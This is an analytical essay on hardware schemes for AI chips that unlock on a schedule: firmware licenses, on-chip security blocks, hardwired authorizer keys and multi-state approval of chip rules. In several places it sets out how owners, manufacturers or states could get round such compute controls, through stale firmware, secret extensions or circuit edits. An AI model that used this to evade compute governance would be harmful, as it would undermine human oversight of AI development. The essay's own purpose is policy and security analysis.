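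The firmware could also enforce minimum waiting times without knowing the date. Each license would set a speed as well as an allowance of cycles. In year one, the chip would do useful work in only one cycle out of four but would count all four against the allowance. If the chip can't run faster than 1.7 GHz, using up a license's 13.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles takes at least 91 days, so the owner would need at least a year to use all four licenses for year one.

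Any error in this count would disadvantage the owner. Time the chip spends switched off would not count toward the next step. If it ran at 1.08 GHz, the H100 NVL's base speed, each quarter would last about 144 days. The chip would also have to store its progress across restarts and block the next license until the current one was finished. Still, this method needs no battery, calendar clock or further help from the authorizer, so it may be the best fit for chips already in use. Petrie expects that a later firmware update could add finer controls of this kind.

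A speed limit would also restrict large training runs more than a work limit does. Under Petrie's licenses, the owner of 10,000 chips could run all of them at full speed for 23 days in the first quarter. With a 25% speed limit, the same work would take the whole quarter.

### Stockpiling as the purpose

Petrie treats stockpiling licenses as an attack. To prevent it, he proposes that the regulator issue new licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. If a chip held one sample license at a time and ran continuously, it would stop within about a week after approvals ended.

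A scheduled unlock requires the buyer to hold a stockpile of licenses, which this defense prevents. The licenses a buyer already holds protect it against a broken promise, but they reduce the regulator's ability to stop the chips by the same amount. Petrie's paper implies this tradeoff when it advises choosing a number of licenses per chip that still lets the regulator stop the chips in an emergency.

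The two sides could agree on a partial stock of licenses. Suppose the buyer always holds licenses for the next year, and the government stops issuing them at the end of year one, just after supplying those for year two. The buyer then gets 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 chip-years, or 30% of the promised 2.5. If the buyer always holds licenses for the next two years, it also gets the 0.75 chip-years for year three, for a total of 60%. The size of the stock acts as a notice period, which the two governments or companies could negotiate as they would in any supply contract.

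Even a partial stock of licenses needs a way to enforce its dates. Otherwise, an owner who expected a refusal could use it all up at full speed before the government acted.

### Who can replace the rules

On an H100 running Petrie's design, Nvidia could override the regulator, but not vice versa, because Nvidia signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key.

Suppose an owner has twelve unused licenses at the end of year one. Nvidia could sign firmware that checks licenses against a different regulator key, and all twelve would fail. It could keep the key but make the meter fall twice as fast, which would halve the value of each license. Or it could remove the license check and unlock the chip early. One signed firmware file could make any of these changes on every chip of the same model, whereas the regulator has to sign a separate license for each chip.

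An authorizer may not bind itself by destroying its private key. If its government has legal power over Nvidia, the government can order new firmware that doesn't need the old key. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each license. That protects against one regulator losing its key or issuing licenses alone, but the manufacturer can still remove the requirement by signing new firmware. Petrie also warns that a thief with the manufacturer's key, or an employee who slips in a modified version, could make altered firmware look genuine.

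Owners have some protection because they install the firmware themselves. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* instructs operators of DGX H100 servers to download the package from a support portal. An owner satisfied with the current schedule could decline later versions. A buyer could also use attestation before the purchase to confirm that the chips run a version that independent auditors have examined, as Petrie recommends for the design in general.

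But owners can face pressure to update. To get licensing firmware onto chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law or making it a condition of keeping the warranty or favorable export treatment. A government or manufacturer could use the same methods to impose firmware that slows the schedule. A chipmaker could also put the slower schedule in the same file as unrelated security fixes that the owner may need.

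### When rollback protection helps the owner

Petrie uses rollback protection to help the party imposing the restrictions. Under his proposal, owners would raise the chip's counter when they first install the licensing firmware and prove by attestation that they had done so. The counter also has to rise after each security fix, or owners could keep using a signed version with a known flaw.

The same counter can protect the owner's schedule. Suppose version 5 requires a new license every week and version 6 contains the four-year schedule. Once the counter reaches 6, a later government or a hostile data center operator can't restore version 5. Nvidia would have to sign a new version to remove the schedule. If version 7 removes it and the counter rises to 7, the owner can't go back to version 6, even with a genuine signed copy, because the counter only compares version numbers.

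Some firmware updates can be reversed and others can't. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, H100-generation systems that use its confidential computing features can't return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after moving to 1.8.0 or later. Yet NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* gives DGX H100 operators a procedure for installing an older version. The CHIPS Alliance design shows how a manufacturer can allow some downgrades and block others. Each signed firmware file contains a security version number, and the start-up code compares only that number with the fuses. The manufacturer can leave the number unchanged for a minor release, so that older versions can still be installed, or raise it to block them.

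A careful owner would test new firmware on a few chips before updating the rest, which would catch a version that immediately rejected the existing licenses. The test probably wouldn't catch a version installed in year two that changed only what happened in year four, so the owner would need somebody to inspect the code.

Storing the regulator's public key in unchangeable memory, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, would stop the manufacturer from substituting another key. This would be hard on chips already sold, because a 384-bit key fingerprint like Caliptra's may need more fuse bits than a chip has to spare. Even with the key fixed in hardware, the firmware would still read the license, run the meter and halt the chip, so a new version could ignore the license. Preventing that requires circuits that check licenses and stop the chip without relying on firmware the manufacturer can replace.

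## Thousands of separate locks built into each chip

A manufacturer can remove a license check from a chip's firmware with an update. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed building the check into the chip's circuits instead, in thousands of separate copies called security blocks. Each block controls a small operation that the chip can't work without, and stops performing it when its license runs out. Petrie was mainly concerned with physical attacks. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks instead of a single check, without damaging the circuits around them. The design also prevents the manufacturer from removing the check later, because a firmware update can't rewire a chip.

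The blocks could only go into new chips, and according to Ansari no working prototype exists.

### From request to halt

Each time the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. A block then works as follows:

1. It generates a nonce, in this case a random 128-bit number, which the chip passes to its owner.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce and a stated amount of use, and returns it.
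4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are correct, it adds the amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

Suppose a block generates the number 5831 and receives a license for 5831 that allows a million operations. The owner can't use the license twice, because the block's next request will contain a different number, such as 2207. Real nonces are long enough to make a repeat practically impossible. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licenses per block per day, would use about 36 trillion licenses in five years. The chance that a new nonce matches one from any of those licenses is about 1 in 10²⁵.

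The controlled operation can be very simple. In one of Petrie's examples, a block reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for 0 and right for 1. If blocks like this stop, data no longer reaches the right place and the chip's results are useless.

The blocks need regular approval because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The design therefore treats a missing approval as a refusal, like any other renewal scheme.

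### What the blocks cost

Most of each block is a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari says 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight" once designers add protection against two kinds of attack. An attacker can disturb the voltage to make a circuit skip a check, or measure the circuit's power use to work out a secret key. The second attack matters less for the main design, because its blocks contain only public keys, which are not secret. Even if each block needed four times as many transistors, all the blocks together would take up only 2% of the chip.

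The design work may be a bigger obstacle than the chip area. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into an already crowded layout, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate owners from using their chips. The chip also has to send out its nonces, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes of data, although 10,000 nonces of 128 bits would take 160 kilobytes. He notes that operators of data centers with no outside connection may worry that someone could use this channel to smuggle out information.

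In return, the blocks should be hard to defeat in bulk. The design is meant to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. An attacker using an ion beam to edit the circuits would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. Ansari thinks this would be too expensive at scale even for a state, and sees more danger in a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture. To guard against this, Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. A buyer relying on an unlock schedule would want the same inspection.

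### Why the main design needs a live authorizer

As with nonce requests in the firmware design, nobody can sign a year-three license before the block makes its request. The authorizer can't sign a reply to every possible number in advance, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and signing them all would take about 10²² years at a billion signatures a second.

A license large enough for the rest of the chip's life, issued on the day the limit reaches 100%, wouldn't help either, because the owner would lose the allowance at the first restart. Petrie also suggests detectors that reset the allowance when they sense tampering, so a false alarm could erase it too.

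The chip can follow a schedule only while the authorizer keeps issuing licenses. The authorizer could issue daily licenses worth six hours of full-speed work in year one, 12 in year two, 18 in year three and 24 from then on. The owner would need about 1,100 daily approvals to reach full capacity, and another every day after that. If the authorizer stopped issuing licenses, the owner would lose the capacity already unlocked as well as the next increase. To handle interrupted communications, Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, satellite links and hand-carried storage devices, but none of these would help if the authorizer refused to sign new licenses.

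Internet engineers have dealt with the same tradeoff. Software can ask an online service whether a website's security certificate is still valid. *RFC 9654* (Sharma) explains that a random nonce in the question ties the signed answer to that question, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new. But busy services prefer to sign answers in advance, which they can't do if each question contains a nonce. *RFC 9919* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues) recommends that these services leave the nonce out. The software instead checks that the current time falls between two dates in the answer, which requires an accurate clock. Petrie's blocks have no clock, so they depend on a live signer.

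The authorizer could free the chips permanently, without changing the blocks, by giving the owner the private key, though Petrie doesn't propose this. The owner could then use an ordinary computer to sign the licenses the chips request after every restart. This would work only for the final step, because anyone with the key can sign licenses of any size and couldn't be held to 50%. The key would also unlock every other chip that accepts it, including stolen ones, so each buyer's chips would need their own key. An authorizer that kept the key until the final date could still refuse to hand it over, unless it had already given the owner an encrypted copy that became readable on that date.

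### Counting requests instead of using random numbers

Because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is working properly, Petrie also describes a block that doesn't need one. The block forms its nonce from its own ID and a count of the licenses it has used, so block 42 would use 42-0, then 42-1, then 42-2. It records each license by burning an antifuse, a type of one-time fuse. Daily licenses over five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million in a chip with 10,000 blocks.

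IETF's *RFC 8954*, the standard that preceded Sharma's, warns that an attacker who can predict a nonce can collect replies to it in advance. A scheduled unlock could use this weakness by having the authorizer, on the day of sale, sign replies to every request that block 42 will ever make and give them all to the buyer. This is an inference from the design. Petrie does not suggest it, and it runs counter to his aim of cutting off unauthorized users.

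The managers of the internet's address system already sign in advance. Computers can use a chain of signatures, leading back to a single root key, to check that the answer to an address lookup is genuine. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the managers normally prepare a quarter's signatures at a time, divided into 10-day slots. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* in April 2020, they signed for the next three quarters at once, which was possible because they knew in advance what they had to sign. They told RIPE Labs (2020) that the extra signatures gave them more time to deal with the pandemic before they had to meet again.

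As in the firmware version, a counter enforces the order of the licenses but not their dates, so the blocks would need a way to check the date. Giving each block its own battery-powered clock would be impractical, and a shared clock would recreate the single weak point the design is meant to remove. Since the blocks can already check signatures, they could accept signed dates from an outside server, although the server's operator could withhold them. These dates need no nonce, because replaying an old one can't unlock anything early.

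Each license would also have to set a speed. Each block would need one more antifuse, which the final license would burn to release the block permanently. Without that antifuse, the owner would still need a new license after every restart and would eventually run out of licenses.

If the chip were permanently released at the start of year four, it would use 1,096 daily licenses without any restarts. A 2,000-bit counter would leave about 900 spare, enough for about 25 restarts a month. Restarts would put the count out of step with the calendar, so the authorizer would have to sign three versions of each reply, one for each year's speed and start date. If a signature takes 64 bytes, a common size, the signatures for one chip would fill about 4 gigabytes.

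The large number of blocks makes the permanent release harder for an honest owner too, because every block has to open. If each antifuse burned correctly 99.99% of the time, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have only a 37% chance of opening completely on the first attempt, so the circuit would have to detect failures and try again. The release also gives attackers a better target, because a block stays open once its antifuse is burned, and an attacker could work through the chip one block at a time. In the main design, a block that someone has tricked into working goes back to zero at the next restart.

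A scheduled unlock would also rule out mixing different kinds of block, which Petrie recommends so that no single flaw opens the whole chip. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits and requires a random selection of them, for example 50 a month. To cover every possible selection in advance, the authorizer would have to give the owner all 10,000 bits. If any of a chip's essential operations depended on these blocks, the chip would still need a live authorizer.

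Random requests and an allowance that disappears at every restart are the features that best stop a stolen chip, but they also make an unattended unlock hardest. The table compares the main design with the counter variant, assuming that the counter variant has all the additions above and that the signed dates keep arriving.

| Event | Random requests | Counted requests with licenses signed in advance |
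|---|---|---|
| Authorizer disappears or refuses to reply | Chip stops | Chip follows the schedule |
| Thief takes only the chip | Chip stops | Chip stops |
| Thief takes the chip and its stored licenses | No stock of licenses exists | Chip follows the schedule for the thief |
| Thief takes the chip after its permanent release | No permanent release exists | Chip works indefinitely |

An owner could reduce the risk of theft by storing the licenses in a different building from the chips, but only until the permanent release. A government restricting the chips would also have to worry that the owner could sell the chips and licenses together to a buyer the government would not have approved.

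### Authorizer keys that nobody can replace

In the main design, the authorizer's public keys are part of the chip's wiring, fixed by the patterns the factory uses to make the chip. Petrie prefers this to writing the keys into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could enter the wrong keys by accident or on purpose.

This takes away much of the manufacturer's power over a scheduled unlock. Nvidia could not use a firmware update to substitute another authorizer's key, make the allowance fall faster or remove the license check, so it could not bring the unlock forward. It could still delay the unlock, because the chip has to carry nonces out and licenses in, probably through a small controller that runs the manufacturer's firmware. The blocks would detect a forged license from this controller, but could do nothing if it delivered no licenses. The manufacturer also builds the keys into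 the chip, so a buyer would have to check that they were the agreed ones.

The drawback is that nobody can replace a hardwired key. The internet's root key can be replaced, but the process is slow. Its managers created a new key in 2024 because they were changing the hardware that stores it, and published it in January 2025. According to ICANN, the organization responsible for the root key, computers that check signatures had to observe the new key for 30 days before trusting it automatically. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that the switch took place as planned on October 11, 2026. Chips with hardwired keys could not make such a switch, so if attackers destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently. If attackers stole the key, they could sign unlimited licenses, and nobody could make existing chips reject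 them. The same forgery would be possible if a quantum computer broke the signature algorithm, which is why Petrie wants some blocks to use other algorithms.

He recommends guarding against loss with encrypted backups in several places, specialized hardware for storing keys, and strict physical security. To guard against theft, he recommends a quorum, so that several parties must cooperate to use the key, and separate keys for different batches of chips. The internet's root key has similar protection. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes two secure sites, in California and Virginia, where a set number of trusted representatives must take part before anyone can use the key.

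These remedies can work against each other, since every backup gives a thief another target and a strict quorum makes loss more likely. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to void its 2025 election. Counting the votes required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee lost his. If each of three trustees has an independent 2% chance of losing a key, a rule requiring all three fails about 5.9% of the time, while a rule requiring any two fails about 0.12% of the time. Losing the keys to locked chips would be harder to fix than a voided election, because the owners would have to buy new chips.

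Separate keys for each batch would limit the damage from either loss or theft. If the authorizer signed every license up to the permanent release in advance and gave them to the owner of chips with counted requests, losing its key would no longer matter. The authorizer could even destroy the key to prove that it would never sign an earlier release. If firmware handled the licensing, a government could still have the chips unlocked early by ordering a new version from the chipmaker. Building the key and the license check into the wiring would prevent this, but the government could still order firmware that kept the licenses from reaching the blocks.

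## Chips whose rules several states must sign: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Hardwired keys prevent a manufacturer from rewriting a chip's restrictions, but they also prevent anyone else from correcting them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, whose rules can change if several named parties sign the change. The parties would be rival states or groups of states, and the rules could cover anything the chip can check, such as the size of a training run. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, had the original idea, and Aarne and Petrie worked out the details in three reports commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

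The papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees don't propose increasing capacity on set dates. They do discuss a "ratchet" under which rules can loosen but never tighten. This is closer to a scheduled unlock than any other published idea.

### A second processor in a sealed case

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a case with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could monitor the work and block it. To hold a chip at 25%, the processor could count the chip's operations and stop passing on work once the chip had used its hourly allowance.

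The case detects break-ins. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest running a fine conductor through its walls, so that a drill or probe would change the conductor's electrical properties. The case could then destroy the chip with a voltage surge or by burning antifuses throughout it. A seal that only shows tampering is enough for checking a chip's past use, but a limit on future use needs the destructive response, because an owner who breaks in during year one gains the locked 75% of capacity even if an inspector notices later.

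A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off, and it could also run the secure clock that Petrie's firmware design lacks. The case has to let out the chip's heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states could probably defeat the best cases on sale today. They guess that the whole system could add 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances without being a significant burden, or 5% where regulation requires it.

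Nvidia signs its own chips' firmware, but it could not change a flexHEG's rules alone. The guarantee processor has separate firmware and accepts only updates that the approving states have signed, so Nvidia could not trigger an unlock early. It could still delay one by signing firmware that slowed the AI chip itself, since the guarantee processor can restrict the chip but can't make it run faster. A quicker version of the design would use processors already inside Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia would have to sign their firmware, which would give it back most of its control.

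The states also have to trust whoever builds the guarantee processor and loads their public keys into it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one chip from a sabotaged batch of 1,000, but about a 10% chance if the batch were 100.

Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This is dangerous for a buyer because the restricting bloc could deliberately design its processor to give a different output. With three processors from different makers, the chip could use the majority output.

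### Approval by three blocs

Under k-of-n approval, an update needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. Suppose Bloc A sells chips to Bloc C and wants to limit them at first, and Bloc B is a third party. The guarantee processor stores each bloc's public key. When an update arrives, the processor ignores signatures from anyone else, counts each bloc once even if it signs twice, and accepts the update if the count reaches k.

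| | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | All three together | Any two |
| Who can block a change? | Any one | Any two |
| Can A and B slow a schedule already in the rules? | No, C can refuse | Yes |
| Can A alone stop a step that needs new signatures? | Yes | No, if B and C sign |

If a change needs signatures from k of n parties, it takes n − k + 1 parties to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. Under a 2-of-3 rule, their figure would imply that any one bloc could veto a change, when it actually takes two.

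The best voting rule for C depends on whether the schedule is already on the chip. If it is, C wants changes to be difficult, and a 3-of-3 rule lets it veto any slowdown. But if each step needs new signatures, the same rule lets either A or B keep the chip at 25%. C should therefore insist that the first version all three sign include every step.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write rules that slow a type of chip used mainly by one state, so they expect major states to demand a veto. Smaller states might share a single vote, so a buyer in one of them would depend on the rest of the group. Large multinational companies might also negotiate a vote. If Nvidia got one, it would gain a formal say over the schedule.

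An update can also change the voting rule. Under a 2-of-3 rule, A and B could sign an update that removes C's key, ending its vote permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a setting within a fixed range. For a schedule, that range would have to rise on each unlock date. If any two blocs could set the limit anywhere between 25% and 100%, A and B could hold C at 25% forever without changing the code.

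### Updates that expire

In the basic system that Aarne and Petrie describe, every approver must sign each update, as in a 3-of-3 scheme. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, which the chip tracks with its clock. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks. The first versions might last only a month so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly.

Expiry stops a state from keeping old, looser rules while its rivals obey new ones. But if negotiations fail, expiry could also shut down every chip under the agreement. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could cause this on purpose by refusing to sign anything.

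Aarne and Petrie would therefore require fewer signatures to extend the life of the current version, perhaps just one or perhaps a majority. Requiring fewer signatures makes cheating easier. Suppose all three blocs sign version 8, which is stricter than version 7. If one signature can extend a version, A could secretly extend version 7 and keep using it in a hidden data center, where the chips could not detect that version 8 existed.

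Requiring two signatures would stop A from doing this alone, but any two blocs could then refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Attestation and rollback protection would help, but A could claim that the chips in its hidden data center had been lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that records what it has signed. Once A's device had signed version 8 to take effect on April 1, it would not extend version 7 beyond that date. They leave the details to further research.

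### What expiry does to a schedule

If the four-year schedule is part of rules that lapse every three months, C needs 12 extensions before it can use its chips at 100% in year four. Each extension gives the other blocs a chance to stop the unlock, even though all three approved every date at the start. If they refuse to extend the rules at the end of year one and the chips lock, C will have received 0.25 chip-years of the 2.5 it was promised.

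The chance that an extension is approved depends heavily on how many signatures it needs. The next table assumes that each bloc has an independent 2% chance of refusing to sign each extension.

| Signatures needed to extend | Chance that at least one of 12 extensions fails |
|---|---|
| All three | 52% |
| Any two | 1.4% |
| Any one | 0.01% |

In practice, states' refusals would not be independent. If A and B are allies that always sign or refuse together, the chance of failure under the two-signature rule rises from 1.4% to about 22%. A may also delay its refusal until just before a step it particularly dislikes.

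The one-signature rule is safest for C, which could extend the schedule itself for as long as it kept its key. But expiry could then no longer force C to adopt stricter rules, because even if C had agreed to them, it could secretly extend the old version, as A did in the example above.

In the global agreement that Aarne and Petrie have in mind, a state that blocked an extension would also stop its own chips, so refusing would harm it unless it had found a way around the rules. A scheduled unlock is more likely to be part of a sale, in which the seller's own chips have no such limit. The seller could then stop the buyer's chips and lose only future business.

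*flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) lists confidentiality, integrity and availability among the security properties the hardware should have. A chip that stops working because governments can't agree has poor availability.

If the rules never lapse, C is safe from a refusal, but any mistakes in the rules also persist until C installs a correction. The two sides don't bear this risk equally. Suppose a bug keeps the chip at 50% when year three begins. C will want to install a correction if the approvers sign one. If the bug instead lets the chip run at 100% from the first day, C has no reason to install one.

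### The permissive ratchet

Under a permissive ratchet, later versions of a chip's rules may loosen its restrictions but never tighten them. Aarne and Petrie imagine that governments might adopt one after a major AI incident. Governments would suddenly agree the danger was real but would not know how far it extended, so they would treat any large computation as dangerous until someone showed it was safe. The first rules would ban everything above a moderate amount of compute, and later versions would add exceptions.

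At first, these rules would cover almost none of the world's existing chips. Governments would pause frontier AI research and put the restricted chips in data centers that ran approved models. Research would gradually move to the new chips, and as the rules loosened, the chips could take over most of the work of running AI models.

The easiest way to create a ratchet is to make updates optional. Owners can then install versions that give them more and ignore any that take something away. They don't have to worry, for example, that a future update will make their chips report to a government.

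A scheduled unlock needs all its dates in the first version of the rules, where the ratchet protects them from later changes. If the first version limits C's chips to 25% and says nothing about later years, the ratchet stops anyone from lowering the limit but doesn't require anyone to raise it.

As with Petrie's firmware, outside pressure to update could still defeat a ratchet that relies on the owner's right to decline updates. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could itself reject any update that lowered the limit for any year. It would accept 25/60/80/100 in place of 25/50/75/100, but reject 40/50/70/100, which allows more work in total but lowers the limit for year three. The chip can easily compare four numbers, but it can't in general determine whether one program is stricter than another. The code that reads the numbers would also have to be unchangeable, or an update could make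 the chip ignore the numbers without altering them.

Aarne and Petrie object to ratchets for several reasons. Under a ratchet, the approvers can't force owners to fix a security flaw, even one that lets owners escape the rules entirely. The approvers also can't add restrictions or a new means of enforcement if evidence of a new danger emerges. In many cases, Aarne and Petrie would rather start with fairly permissive rules and tighten them if the evidence justified it.

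Aarne and Petrie also point out that better algorithms could make a fixed limit on compute more dangerous over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the schedule lets a chip perform four times as many operations in year four as in year one. Each operation would by then accomplish 27 times as much, so the owner's effective capacity would grow 108-fold. They note that the world would face this problem anyway, because governments can't control older chips that have no flexHEG.

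For a scheduled unlock, security flaws are the most serious of these problems. The buyer is paying partly for the assurance that restrictions can't be added later, and the restricting government can account for better algorithms when it chooses the percentages. But a security flaw could let the buyer unlock all the compute on the first day. The approvers could encourage the owner to install a fix by bundling it with something the owner wants, such as 60% of the compute instead of 50% in year two. Aarne and Petrie mention another incentive, which is to block research chips from sharing advanced models with chips that lack a recent update.

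### A fallback that contains the schedule

When its rules expire, a chip could return to a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of permissions that no update can remove, instead of locking. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggested this in an earlier version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), to prevent forced updates from becoming ever more restrictive. Their example of a baseline was a maximum size for a cluster of chips. The 2025 reports add the option of permanently approving particular computations, such as running a model that authorities have judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

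The baseline could also contain the four-year schedule, though none of the reports proposes this. If A and B then refused to sign an extension in year two, C's chips would return to the baseline and run at 50%. In year three they would rise to 75% without anyone's signature, so A and B could no longer delay the unlock by refusing to sign.

The baseline would also make updates useful only for offering C more than the schedule allows. If the approvers published a version with a 30% limit in year two, C could decline it, wait for the current version to lapse and continue at 50%. But the blocs could offer C 70% in year two if it accepted inspections, and let the offer expire if the inspections stopped.

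C would still have to choose updates carefully, because each update sets its own lifetime. An update with a 30% limit and a ten-year lifetime could keep the chip from returning to the baseline until long after the schedule had ended. The hardware would need to enforce a maximum lifetime, such as three months, that no update could change.

Petrie and Aarne note that a baseline is hard to set at the right level. A high baseline leaves the approvers little to control, and a low one hardly protects the owner. With a schedule, the baseline starts low and rises, so the approvers control three-quarters of the chip's capacity in year one and none in year four.

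Again, the main drawback is that nobody can fix a flaw in the baseline without the owner's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early flexHEGs, but their examples require the chip to work out the size of its cluster or recognize an approved computation. A baseline of four dates and four speed limits would be much simpler, so engineers could check it far more thoroughly before making the chip. Enforcing it would still depend on the clock, the meter and the sealed case.

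Another idea from Petrie and colleagues would produce a schedule without a baseline. They suggest "binding commitments", in which owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed time and can't revoke it early. The chip can prove to others that the commitment exists. On the day of sale, C could make three commitments:

- to stay at or below 25% for one year
- to stay at or below 50% for two years
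- to stay at or below 75% for three years

The chip would obey the lowest limit in force. When the one-year commitment ended, the lowest limit would become 50%, then 75%, and after three years no limit would remain. Expiry helps the buyer here because it removes a restriction rather than the permission to run. Before shipping the chips, A could check the commitments, and the later increases would not need its signature.

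Petrie and colleagues instead wanted rival states to make matching commitments and renew them well before the commitments expired, so that a state planning to quit would give the others some warning. In a scheduled unlock, C would let its commitments expire. This would unlock the chip only if no other rule locked it and no approver could add one.

### Would rival states keep to the rules?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. If one side secretly breaks the agreement, a race begins, which may end in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise, one side wins and the other gets 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement first is:

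value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning

Cooperation is stable as long as breaking the agreement has an expected value below 1, the value of cooperating. Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning, so cooperation holds if that chance is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. Cheating is worth 0.81 to a party with a 60% chance of winning and 1.08 to one with an 80% chance, so only the second gains by cheating.

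They chose 10% partly because of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expected the risk to be higher without international coordination. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, particularly the value of winning.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cooperation holds if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
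|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |

If the risk is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a side that is certain to win the race. By Aarne and Petrie's own inequality, this threshold is 1 minus the reciprocal of the value of winning, or 33% when winning is worth 1.5. They mistakenly give it as the reciprocal itself, or 67%.

In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.5, the threshold in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. The model also assumes that every violation is a complete break and every race ends in total victory or defeat. Aarne and Petrie think its general conclusions would hold under more realistic assumptions.

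The model's most important omission for a scheduled unlock is change over time. It holds the value of cooperation at 1, but A may value the agreement less as C's chips gain capacity. If the agreement were worth only 0.8 to A by year four, A would cheat at any chance of winning above 0.59. So an agreement that was stable when the blocs signed it could be unstable three years later. The model also doesn't cover a state that openly refuses to sign an extension, which is the greater danger when the schedule is written into rules that expire.

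Aarne and Petrie suspect that an agreement to verify each other's work would be more stable than rules enforced by the chips. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can immediately stop complying too, whereas chips that enforce rules would keep restricting the side that was cheated. In the example, if A broke the wider agreement in year two, C's chips would still run at 50% until the next date.

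### How soon such chips could exist

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time chipmakers begin work. If they began in December 2026, chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace the others between 2030 and 2034. The estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. Slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer.

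*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the same concern about older chips, which would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. This is a serious problem for a worldwide agreement but less so for a scheduled unlock. A government selling 10,000 locked chips only needs the lock on those chips, as long as the buyer can't easily get unrestricted ones elsewhere. A scheduled unlock therefore only has to wait for the chip to be redesigned, which would take one to four years, or perhaps less if a single chip model is enough.

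Adding the parts to existing chips might be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy a version in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. The project would modify the network card that connects each AI chip to the rest of the data center. They hoped flexHEGs would be deployed at scale by 2027. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) still cites their warning that the technology could take several years.

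Developers have built some of the parts. The 2024 proposal described work on a proof of concept, made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 per unit, that was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. TamperSec is developing sealed cases for AI hardware, according to a hiring notice jonathan h posted on LessWrong. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports an estimate that convincing prototypes of the full system would take about 18 months of concerted work.

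The approval system is less developed. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, and rated the idea speculative. He leaves open what should happen when one of the parties doesn't respond. The designers of a scheduled unlock would have to settle this before the sale, and the buyer would want the schedule to continue in that case.

Ansari also considers the guarantee processor a single point of failure, and notes that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's data through it would slow the chip. His main objection to remote shutdown is that many states would not accept a foreign power's ability to disable their chips. A baseline that contains the schedule would partly answer this objection, because the approvers could no longer shut down the chips by refusing to sign.

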